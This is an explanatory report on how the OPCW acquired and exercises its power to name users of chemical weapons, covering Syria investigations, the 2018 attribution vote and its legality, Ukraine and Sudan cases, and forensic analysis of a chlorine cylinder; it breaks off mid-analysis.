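# How the OPCW names and penalises users of chemical weapons, and whether an AI treaty body could do the same

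## The chemical weapons treaty and who could name a culprit before 2018

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a 1993 treaty, in force since April 1997, that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states, and the only United Nations members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Convention. Its inspectors check what members declare about their stocks and chemical plants, and watch weapons being destroyed.

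For its first two decades, the OPCW had no standing power to identify who had used a chemical weapon. Its members voted to give it that power in June 2018. They suspended Syria's voting rights over chemical attacks in April 2021 and restored them in July 2026. They have never penalised Russia under the treaty's compliance article for the poisonings of the former spy Sergei Skripal and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A treaty to limit the development of artificial intelligence would raise the same question of whether an international body can name a violator and impose a meaningful penalty, and the OPCW is one of the few bodies with a record on it.

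### What the Convention bans

Under *Article I* of the treaty (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each member agrees "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Members must also destroy the chemical weapons and production facilities they already have.

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That definition covers many ordinary industrial products, so the treaty uses purpose to decide which chemicals count as weapons. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists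 call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes prohibition as the treaty's default condition, which means that the rule also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

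The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which tell inspectors what to check. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, Schedule 2 for dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 for those it may make in bulk. Newcomers often mistake the Schedules for the list of banned weapons, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Sarin and sulfur mustard are on Schedule 1. Chlorine is on none of the Schedules, and a waterworks can lawfully hold tonnes of it, but it is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives it as an example of a choking agent.

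Sarin in a soil sample is close to proof of a chemical weapon, because almost nobody makes sarin for any other reason. Traces of chlorine are much weaker evidence until investigators show how the gas got there.

### Who decides inside the OPCW

*Article VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets up three organs. The Conference of the States Parties (the Conference) is the yearly meeting of all member states, each with one vote. The Executive Council (the Council) has 41 members, which the Conference elects for two-year terms: ten from the Western group, nine each from Africa and Asia, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, five from Eastern Europe, and one from either Asia or Latin America, in alternation. The Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) is the professional staff, including inspectors, under a Director-General. None of them may take instructions from any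 government.

A compliance case is supposed to move up through these organs. If the Secretariat has doubts about a member's compliance and cannot resolve them with that member, it must inform the Council. The Council consults the state and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If that fails, the Council can recommend measures to the Conference, and in particularly grave and urgent cases it can go straight to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Only the Conference can impose the penalties in Article XII, which include suspending a member's rights, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties* page. Nobody can expel a member. A state loses its vote automatically only if it is two full years behind on its dues, and the Conference can excuse it.

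Article VIII gives none of the three organs the specific task of identifying who carried out an attack, but it allows the Conference and the Council to delegate further functions to the Secretariat.

The two political organs count votes differently, and the difference determines the outcome in many cases. In the Conference, members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to reach consensus. After that, a decision needs two-thirds of members "present and voting", which the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) defines as members casting a valid yes or no vote. Abstentions therefore don't count, and a decision passes with at least two yes votes for every no, provided that a majority of all members is present to make a quorum.

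How far this can go became clear in April 2002, when the United States asked a special session of the Conference to dismiss the first Director-General, José Bustani. Forty-eight states voted in favour, seven against, and 43 abstained. The motion passed with 87 per cent of the votes that counted, although fewer than half of the states taking part had supported it. (A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later quashed the dismissal.)

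In the Council that motion would have failed. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) require the support of two-thirds of all members on matters of substance, which is 28 of 41 regardless of how many attend or vote. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and a motion with 27 votes in favour and 14 abstentions fails. FDD (2021), an advocacy think tank in Washington, analysed the voting patterns of OPCW members and classed 27 states as adverse voters that side with Russia and another 38 as frequent abstainers. The labels are debatable, but on the Council a frequent abstainer is as useful to an accused state as an adverse voter.

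In one case, the drafters required votes to stop action rather than to approve it. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the whole Council, 31 states, vote to stop it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed.

### Syria joins, and a mission that could not assign blame

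On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks, Syria joined the Convention and agreed to give up its chemical arsenal under a deal negotiated by the United States and Russia. OPCW staff began verifying Syria's declarations in November 2013, according to *Chemical and biological security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The head of the joint UN and OPCW operation reported that 96 per cent of the declared stockpile was gone by September 2014.

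The figure covered only what Syria had declared. In early 2015 inspectors found traces of ingredients for sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. Disarmament of this kind also did not cover chlorine, which any country has reason to keep for treating water.

Reports of chlorine attacks in Syria began to come in in the spring of 2014. On 29 April the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, and the Syrian government agreed to it. On 27 May, during the mission's first attempt at a field visit, a roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle on the way to opposition-held Kafr Zita, and gunmen detained some of the team. The mission later interviewed 37 witnesses in a safe place outside Syria. Based on their evidence, it described chlorine attacks on three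 villages that had killed 13 people, in which helicopters dropped barrel bombs (improvised bombs in large drums).

The mission did not name a culprit because it "is not mandated to reach conclusions about attributing responsibility", according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017). Readers who knew which side in the war flew helicopters could infer who was responsible, but no government had to respond to an inference that the OPCW had not drawn.

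### The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

The Security Council filled the gap on 7 August 2015 with resolution 2235, which Russia also voted for. The resolution created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators led by a panel of three. The team was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments involved in incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used.

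The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism could not make binding findings of criminal liability or compel anyone to hand over documents. Its panel set its own standard, which required sufficient credible and reliable evidence that a party had been involved. For each case, the investigators tried to establish the time, weather, point of impact, munition, delivery method, damage and medical effects, and the panel named an actor only where these were consistent with one another. The Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) says that the team reviewed more than 200 interview transcripts, 8,500 pages of documents and 450 videos for the first nine cases. The team never visited the sites, because the fighting made visits too dangerous and some of the attacks had happened more than two years earlier.

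The attack on Qmenas, a village in Idlib, on 16 March 2015 illustrates the panel's reasoning. In August 2016 the panel accepted that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a device on the village, but it could not tell whether the device held explosives or chlorine. Further work resolved this question. Two witnesses near the impact described a strong smell straight after it, and patients from Qmenas arrived at a nearby hospital that evening with symptoms of chlorine exposure. Photographs and satellite images showed discoloured, unhealthy plants at the spot. A defence institute judged from the crater that the device had fallen from high up, possibly more than 1,000 metres. The panel found no evidence that any opposition group had been flying a helicopter there. In October 2016 it attributed the attack to the Syrian armed forces.

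Five of the nine cases remained unresolved. The investigators established that Syrian forces had carried out air strikes at Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, but somebody had removed the remains of the device, and they could not rule out that a conventional bomb had hit chemicals already on the ground. Their willingness to leave such cases unresolved makes their findings in the other cases more credible.

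The team also did not identify the individuals responsible. It traced the helicopters in the three Syrian government cases to two airbases, Hama and Humaymim, and identified the brigade that owned most of the helicopters there, but it could not confirm who had been in command. Syria had told the team that no flight plans existed. *Letter dated 10 October 2016*, from Syria's UN ambassador (Ja’afari, 2016), then forwarded government comments that referred to a national committee's review of flight plans. The team again asked which units had supplied the plans, and had received no answer when it reported that month.

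In 2017 the team took up two more attacks. At Umm Hawsh, near Aleppo, sulfur mustard had injured two women in September 2016. The mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres and had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State held positions, and the panel held that group responsible. The other case was far larger. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed around 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators examined eight possible scenarios, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017), among them that somebody had staged the incident to incriminate the government. They held Syria responsible. SIPRI lists all six attributions that the team made in its two years:

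| Place | Date | Chemical | Party held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

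The Security Council had last renewed the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate in November 2016, for a year that ended on 16 November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings reached the Council, Russia vetoed an American draft to extend it for another year. On 16 November it vetoed a second American draft, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for a short extension to give negotiators more time, so the mechanism closed.

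Russia objected to the investigators' methods, above all to their never having visited Khan Shaykhun. The objection had some merit, and the panel itself accepted that a visit would have been valuable. It had decided against one because an armed group on the UN's terrorist list held the town, and because someone had disturbed the crater and then filled it with concrete, leaving little to examine. People can reasonably differ over how much the lack of a visit weakens the finding. But Russia, Syria's military ally in the war, did not have to persuade anyone, because a permanent member of the Security Council can end an investigation with a single vote, whatever the quality of the work. In the OPCW, Russia had one vote in the Conference, like every other member, and no veto.

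The Fact-Finding Mission continued under its existing mandate. In April 2018, a month after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks later and took samples. They had the authority to report which chemical had been used, but not who had released it.

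## The June 2018 decision that created the power to attribute

Western governments wanted an international body to name the attackers in cases like Douma. Russia's vetoes had blocked this in the Security Council, so they turned to the OPCW's Conference. In January 2018, France had launched a partnership of states against impunity for chemical attacks, and its members called for a special session when they met in Paris on 18 May. Britain made the formal request on 29 May with ten other states, including the United States, Germany and Japan. A special session needs the support of a third of the members, then 65 of 193 states, and the request had reached that number by early June, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018).

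### How Britain won the vote

Delegates from 152 states met in The Hague on 26 June. *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier, 2018), an analysis for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, reports that Russia, Iran and Syria tried to slow the meeting with procedural manoeuvres. Even the agenda had to be put to a vote, and it passed by 98 to 9.

Britain circulated its draft decision on 13 June, consulted other governments, and issued a heavily revised version on 22 June with the support of 30 other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. No amendment won more than 23 votes, and at least 76 states opposed each one, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Russia and China also submitted a draft, but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi, "Standing up to Protect and Uphold the CWC". Burundi withdrew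 that text after the British draft passed, so the Conference never voted on an alternative draft.

The British draft passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in SIPRI's yearbook. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. The 82 states in favour made up 77 per cent of those voting but only 42 per cent of the whole membership. If 18 of the abstaining states had voted no, the draft would have failed.

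India, South Africa and Sudan voted against the decision. OPCW members normally decide by consensus, and Meier notes that they had never made such a radical change to the organisation's procedures by majority vote.

### What the Conference decided

The decision, C-SS-4/DEC.3, is titled *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018). Much of it is condemnation, but in paragraph 7 the Conference drew a legal conclusion from the Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings: if Syria had used chemical weapons after 2013, it could not have declared and destroyed all of them.

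Paragraph 10 created the new power by requiring that the Secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat must also report regularly to the Council and the UN Secretary-General. It may take up only attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use of chemical weapons and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not already reported, so it cannot reopen Khan Shaykhun. Paragraph 9 listed some obvious candidates, including attacks at Ltamenah on three days in March 2017 and at Saraqib in February 2018.

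The Conference set no standard of proof and no rules for choosing investigators, and it did not say what should happen to a state that the Secretariat named. Fernando Arias, the Spanish diplomat who became Director-General in July 2018, had to work out the arrangements, and he created the Investigation and Identification Team to identify who had used chemical weapons.

In paragraph 12 the Conference told the Secretariat to preserve its information and pass it to UN investigators, in particular to a body the General Assembly set up in December 2016 to prepare case files on crimes in Syria. That body can give evidence to courts that have jurisdiction, but it is not itself a court or a prosecutor's office. The OPCW cannot try anybody, so this is the main way its evidence could contribute to a conviction. Meier expected few trials, because Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court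 and Russia had blocked the Security Council from referring the case there. That left national courts, such as Germany's.

Paragraph 19 applies worldwide but does not order any action. In it, the Conference affirmed that those responsible for any chemical attack on a member's territory "should be identified" and stressed "the added value" of independent investigations by the Secretariat. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, had wanted the OPCW to be able to name those behind future attacks, but outside Syria he got little more than a statement of principle. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Arias said that a general power to investigate in any member state had been "out of the question" in June 2018.

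### Who can ask for help under paragraph 20

Paragraph 20 is the practical provision for cases outside Syria. If a member is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory and asks for help, the Director-General "can provide technical expertise" to identify those responsible and may bring in outside experts. The investigation remains the member's own. Arias argued that the Secretariat's participation would make a national report more credible.

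Only the state where the attack happened can invoke paragraph 20. A neighbouring country cannot, nor can the home country of a victim attacked abroad. If the suspected government controls the territory, it is therefore the only one that can ask for help in finding the culprit. For that reason, paragraph 20 would have been useless against the Syrian government in 2018 and is equally useless for a poisoning inside Russia.

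It suits a country like Ukraine much better, because Ukraine can collect evidence on its own side of the front line. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 9,905 cases of Russian forces using munitions with hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and June 2025, according to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2025). Most of the identified munitions were grenades filled with riot control agents, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The total should be treated with some caution, since the same document says Ukrainian prosecutors had information on more than 6,000 possible cases and had verified 72. Ukraine's security service had also named a Russian colonel as a suspect for allegedly ordering the use of gas grenades in December 2023.

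The OPCW made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine. On such visits, experts analyse samples and report which substance they find, but do not name a culprit. They confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the battlefield. On 7 July 2025 Ukraine cited paragraph 19 and asked for an independent mechanism to investigate alleged attacks on its territory and identify the perpetrators.

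Arias answered that paragraph 19 "is a principle" and gives the Secretariat no task. He said that only the Council or the Conference could set up another investigation like the one in Syria, deciding case by case. The UK government disagreed. Its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* endorsed Ukraine's request and said that members had urged the Secretariat to attribute the attacks under mandates it already had. Arias has the better reading, because the Conference wrote "Decides that the Secretariat shall" in paragraph 10 and used no such words in paragraph 19.

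In the European Leadership Network's *The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, Ahmet Üzümcü, Arias's predecessor, pointed to the remaining option, paragraph 20, as a basis for identifying perpetrators in Ukraine. Ukraine has come closest to using it. In March 2026 Arias told the Council that the Secretariat was supporting Ukraine "in line with" the paragraph, but eight months after the request the two sides were still discussing what further help the Secretariat would give Ukraine's investigations, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By then, no state had obtained the name of a perpetrator through paragraph 20.

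Russia, which in turn accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks, requested a technical assistance visit on the same day as Ukraine. The Secretariat sent Russia a list of questions two weeks later, and Russia did not reply until 17 September, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Russia's request was also unresolved in March 2026.

### The allegations against Sudan

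Sudan's government is suspected of using chemical weapons, and it is also the government entitled to ask the OPCW for help. Its army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In April 2025 the United States determined that the government had used chemical weapons during 2024. The United States imposed sanctions that June and added more in July 2026, including a ban on Sudan's state-owned airlines flying to or from the United States (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

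France 24 reported in November 2025 that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon. In 2026 *The Washington Post* examined videos, documents and messages that pointed to a secret programme to make and test chlorine bombs. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) quotes former OPCW officials on the material. Gareth Williams said that adapting canisters to disperse a toxic gas would breach the Convention even if no one had used them. Lennie Phillips thought the footage was consistent with a weapons programme but found too little information to tell whether an attack had taken place. Their caution is reasonable because chlorine attacks are hard to prove.

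Within the OPCW, members have mostly asked questions. Article IX of the Convention lets any member seek clarification from another, and Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had done so by July 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (March 2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions. Arias told the same Council session that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for anything further and the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

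Sudan set up a national committee to investigate. In an interim report that members received at the Council's July 2026 session, the committee said it had found no evidence for the allegations at the places it had examined. The United States replied that a domestic inquiry could not replace independent verification and called on Sudan to give the Secretariat unhindered access. Sudan's foreign ministry complained that Washington had ignored its invitations to send American experts, Flatoff reports. The ministry also said Sudan was ready to cooperate with OPCW verification, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*.

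Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who succeeded Arias in 2026, told the Conference on 23 November that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical assistance in looking into the reports, and she asked members to share any relevant information. This account comes from *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sudan's statement to that session focused on the work of its national committee, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

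A day after Dallafior spoke, the Conference approved the African members of the Council for the term starting in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) treats this as a diplomatic defeat. It may be one, but Rwanda, which faces no such allegations, also lost its seat. Sudan remains on the Council, which is examining its conduct, until May 2027.

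Under the Convention, any member could request a challenge inspection, which Sudan could not lawfully refuse. If inspectors found chlorine bombs at an army base, there would be little doubt that they were the army's. As of late November 2026, the governments pressing Sudan appear to have requested clarification instead.

### Whether the Conference had the power to do this

Russia rejected the 2018 decision as unlawful from the start. One of its arguments is that attribution belongs to the UN Security Council. The Russian Foreign Ministry argues in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is a major element of that power. This is the weakest part of Russia's case, because naming a state does not coerce it and the Secretariat's findings carry no automatic penalty. Orakhelashvili (2020)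 makes a detailed legal argument against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, but concedes that a mechanism for establishing liability is not inherently the Security Council's monopoly.

Russia also complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but Britain had the majority that the Convention requires. Orakhelashvili is right, however, that winning the vote does not settle whether the OPCW had the power to make the decision. The International Court of Justice said in 1996, in a case about the World Health Organization, that a body can follow every voting rule and still exceed its powers.

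Russia's more serious argument is that the Conference amended the treaty without admitting it. Since no article expressly provides for attribution, Russia says members needed to use the amendment procedure in Article XV. A single vote against defeats an amendment under that procedure, so Russia would have had the veto it lacks in the Conference.

Defenders of the decision rely on three paragraphs of Article VIII, all of which the decision's preamble cites. Paragraph 19 allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises. Under paragraph 20, the Conference reviews compliance and acts to promote the treaty's purpose. Paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference or the Council delegates to it. Defenders argue that together these paragraphs let the Conference ask who broke the ban on using chemical weapons and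 assign the investigative work to the Secretariat. Üzümcü agreed shortly before the vote, saying there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role".

The doctrine of implied powers supports them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that an international organisation has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if its founding treaty does not list them. In 1962 the court applied similar reasoning to UN peacekeeping, which the UN Charter does not mention. It presumed that action suited to one of the UN's stated purposes was within the UN's powers.

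The power to attribute extends work that the Convention already provides for. Orakhelashvili accepts that an organ may do things its treaty does not mention if they belong to a kind of activity the treaty authorises, but he argues that attribution fails this test because verification concerns what weapons a state possesses, while attribution concerns what it did in a particular conflict. However, the Convention's Verification Annex has a whole part on investigating alleged use, which requires inspectors to report any information "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". Paragraph 10 of the decision plainly draws on this requirement when it orders the Secretariat to report information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The decision does go further than the annex, because soldiers can lose weapons and rebels can steal them, so a weapon's origin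 does not always reveal who used it.

Orakhelashvili's best argument is about the division of labour inside the OPCW. Under the treaty, the Secretariat has a modest role and is supposed to leave unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council. He suggests that the Conference might have been able to set up its own investigative body, but instead it gave the Secretariat a "blank cheque" with no safeguards.

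The criticism of the drafting is fair, because a decision this important should have set a standard of proof. It is less convincing as an argument that the decision was unlawful, because the delegation clause in paragraph 37 counts against it, and Orakhelashvili quotes that clause without really answering it. The Secretariat also investigates and reports but has no power to pass judgment on anyone. The Council and the Conference decide whether to act.

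Orakhelashvili adds that OPCW investigators cannot compel a state to let them in, whereas the Security Council had obliged all parties in Syria to cooperate with the Joint Investigative Mechanism. This affects how well investigations will work but has little to do with whether they are lawful. The binding order also did little to help the Mechanism, which never got clear answers about Syria's flight plans. His historical argument is weaker still. He faults the OPCW for not considering attribution essential during chemical attacks such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the organisation did not exist until 1997.

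On balance the defenders have the better case, although no court has ruled on it. If the Conference could lawfully order an investigation in Syria, it could order one in Ukraine or Sudan by the same kind of vote. Paragraph 37 also allows the Council to delegate tasks, but for either country it would be hard to get enough votes.

Meier objected instead on grounds of prudence. Arms control bodies usually keep fact-finding separate from political judgment, which protects inspectors from accusations of taking sides, and identifying a culprit moves the Secretariat closer to judgment. He still thought the decision strengthened the ban on chemical weapons, and he was glad that the work would begin with Syria alone.

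### The fight over the budget

The opponents' next chance came when the Secretariat needed money for the new work. In July 2018 it announced that it would add the cost to its 2019 budget proposal, according to the OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018). Russia's representative put the increase at €4 million, and the Secretariat expected to raise about €1.3 million more in voluntary contributions.

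In October the budget failed in the Council by one vote. Twenty-seven members supported it and only five opposed it, but the eight abstentions in effect counted against it. The matter went to the Conference in November. Iran and Russia forced votes on three amendments and lost them all, and the budget passed with 79 per cent of the votes cast. Russia and China also proposed a working group to review how the Secretariat would carry out the June decision, which might have delayed the work, and lost that vote heavily. McLeish gives the figures:

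| Vote in 2018 | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, June: decision on attribution | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| Council, October: draft budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| Council, October: Russian alternative on the budget | 6 | 21 | 13 | Failed |
| Conference, November: Russian and Chinese working group | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| Conference, November: budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
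| Conference, November: fund for related computer systems | 94 | 26 | 23 | Passed |

Once the Conference had voted to put attribution into the regular budget, every member, including those that called it unlawful, had a legal duty to help pay for it and would eventually lose its vote if it didn't. In a similar dispute over peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice found in a 1962 opinion that the disputed costs were expenses of the UN, although some members denied that the UN had the power to incur them.

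Members did not agree on a budget by consensus again until late 2025, when they approved the 2026 and 2027 budget (Permanent Representation of Germany to the OPCW, 2025). Russia maintained its legal objection. That October its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that any attempt to identify those responsible for violations went beyond the Convention (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025).

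## How investigators reach a finding

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, a year after the vote that authorised its work. It was a small team of investigators and analysts with a legal adviser. According to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the team's staff and the colleagues supporting them came from 13 countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. By March 2026 the team had published five reports covering seven attacks. It attributed six to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State.

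### How the team chooses its cases

By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used, or likely used, in 39 incidents in Syria. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had already attributed six, which left 33, far more than the small team could handle. The team ranked them by the number of casualties, the amount and apparent reliability of the existing evidence, and the chemical involved. It also looked for clusters of similar attacks, and considered how hard it would be to find more information on isolated ones. This produced a provisional list of nine: three attacks in April 2014, one at Marea in 2015, three at Ltamenah in March 2017, and those at Saraqib and Douma in 2018.

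One of the 2014 cases was the 18 April attack on Kafr Zeita, which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had examined but not resolved. The 2018 decision covers cases on which the Mechanism "has not issued a report", and the Mechanism had reported on this one. The team took the phrase to mean cases in which the Mechanism had not reached a conclusion about the culprit. This reading of its mandate is broad but sensible, because otherwise an inconclusive report would have closed a case for good.

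The criteria favour attacks that left good evidence, so the tally of six to one is a poor guide to who carried out the incidents the team has not examined.

The Fact-Finding Mission hands its interviews, samples, laboratory data and any physical remains to the team, which uses them as a starting point and goes back to the laboratories and some of the witnesses. For each of the Ltamenah attacks, the team looked at six kinds of evidence: the military situation and the weather, the munition and its impact, the aircraft and its flight path, the victims' symptoms, the origin of the remnants, and the chemistry.

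### What "reasonable grounds" means

The 2018 decision set no standard of proof, so the Secretariat had to choose one. In the first report, the OPCW (2020) said the team would name a perpetrator only if it had enough reliable and consistent information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the person or organisation was involved. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same test. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply it when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

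"Reasonable grounds" is a minimum standard, and the evidence can exceed it. The team described its conclusions on Ltamenah as "the only ones that could reasonably be reached", which is a stronger claim than the standard requires. But the team does not grade its confidence, so readers cannot tell from the phrase "reasonable grounds" alone how far the evidence for a finding exceeds the minimum.

The team chose a broad definition of "perpetrator" that covers individuals, groups and governments that organise, sponsor or carry out an attack. It does not have to publish the names of individuals. In the public version of the fifth report, the Secretariat blacked out the names of the Syrian commanders and the former president.

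### Investigating without the power to compel

The team cannot summon witnesses or force anyone to hand over documents. It relies on Article VII of the Convention, under which members promise to cooperate with the OPCW. In Syria's case, it also relies on a 2013 Security Council resolution that required "immediate and unfettered access" to sites and people. Syria and some other members refused to recognise the team. In its report on Saraqib, the team called Syria's failure to provide information a breach of the Convention, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon*.

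The team drew no inference about guilt from Syria's refusal to help. This was fair, since a government that regards an investigation as unlawful might refuse even if it were innocent. It also meant that obstruction did not strengthen the case against Syria.

Investigators therefore worked from outside the country. For the first report they interviewed 20 people, obtained satellite images, consulted munitions and weather specialists, and received information or other help from 16 member states. Governments choose what to hand over, and many had taken sides in the war, so the team had to check whether material was authentic and look for separate sources that supported it. It did not pay for help. It also avoided approaching witnesses if contact might put them in danger, so it probably missed some evidence.

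Working at a distance makes it harder to collect evidence before remnants disappear, buildings collapse and memories fade. In a report on Ltamenah, the Fact-Finding Mission noted that direct and immediate access to a site offers the best chance of collecting useful evidence (OPCW, 2017). The OPCW published the report while the war was still keeping inspectors away from many sites.

Syria's position changed only after President Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024. Two months later a member of the team entered Syria for the first time, as part of a delegation led by the Director-General. In September 2025 the new authorities gave the team documents for its investigation of another attack near Kafr Zeita, in October 2016. Syria had not cooperated with any of the team's investigations before.

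### The attack near Kafr Zeita

In the autumn of 2016, opposition forces were advancing on the city of Hama. On the evening of 1 October, lookouts around Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town, warned that a helicopter was coming. Witnesses heard it over a nearby valley, then heard an impact that did not sound like an ordinary explosion. People in and around caves used by an armed group noticed a sharp smell and began to cough and struggle for breath. An underground hospital stood about 300 metres away.

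In the fifth report, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Hama airbase and dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine. The gas injured 35 named people and affected dozens more, but killed nobody. The team had reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. It consulted nine independent experts, none of whom had worked on the incident before. Two toxicologists received anonymised accounts from 28 people and judged the symptoms consistent with an irritant gas such as chlorine.

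The team considered four explanations. An aircraft could have dropped the cylinder, or someone could have launched it from the ground. Someone could also have staged the attack, either by releasing a real chemical and planting a cylinder from an earlier attack, or by placing an empty commercial cylinder at the scene and filming people pretending to be ill. Syria's former government had denied using chemical weapons and argued that chlorine would have been militarily pointless in an open valley.

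The most valuable piece of evidence was the cylinder. The Fact-Finding Mission received it on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack, and the OPCW had kept it ever since. OPCW custody does not cover the period before that date, but authenticated photographs from the morning after the attack help to make up for this, because they show the same cylinder with its head deformed, its valve broken and corrosion on the bare metal.

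### The chemical tests

In October 2024 the team took 12 new samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two of brass from the remains of the valve. Chlorine disperses quickly, so the chemists looked for lasting changes it had made to these materials.

The investigators first examined the inside of the cylinder, because dry chlorine stored in steel forms a thin layer of iron chloride on the metal. Two laboratories independently found 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust from the interior, and the brass inside the valve also contained a lot of chloride. These results showed that the cylinder had held chlorine, but not where or when the gas came out.

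Rust on the outside of the cylinder offered evidence of how the chlorine had escaped. When chlorine meets moist air, it forms acids that corrode exposed steel. Two samples of rust from the neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 on the body. Rust in the countryside, far from the sea, normally contains almost none. The pattern fits a jet of gas from the broken top. A sample from the base ring contained 0.6 milligrams per gram, more than the body despite being farther from the top. The team attributed this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope after the impact.

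The team commissioned new research on the paint. The yellow coating contained fatty acids that react with chlorine to form 9,10-dichlorooctadecanoic acid. This compound was 21 times as concentrated near the cylinder's neck as in a sample from its body. But bleach can produce the same compound, so the paint alone could not show that gas had escaped.

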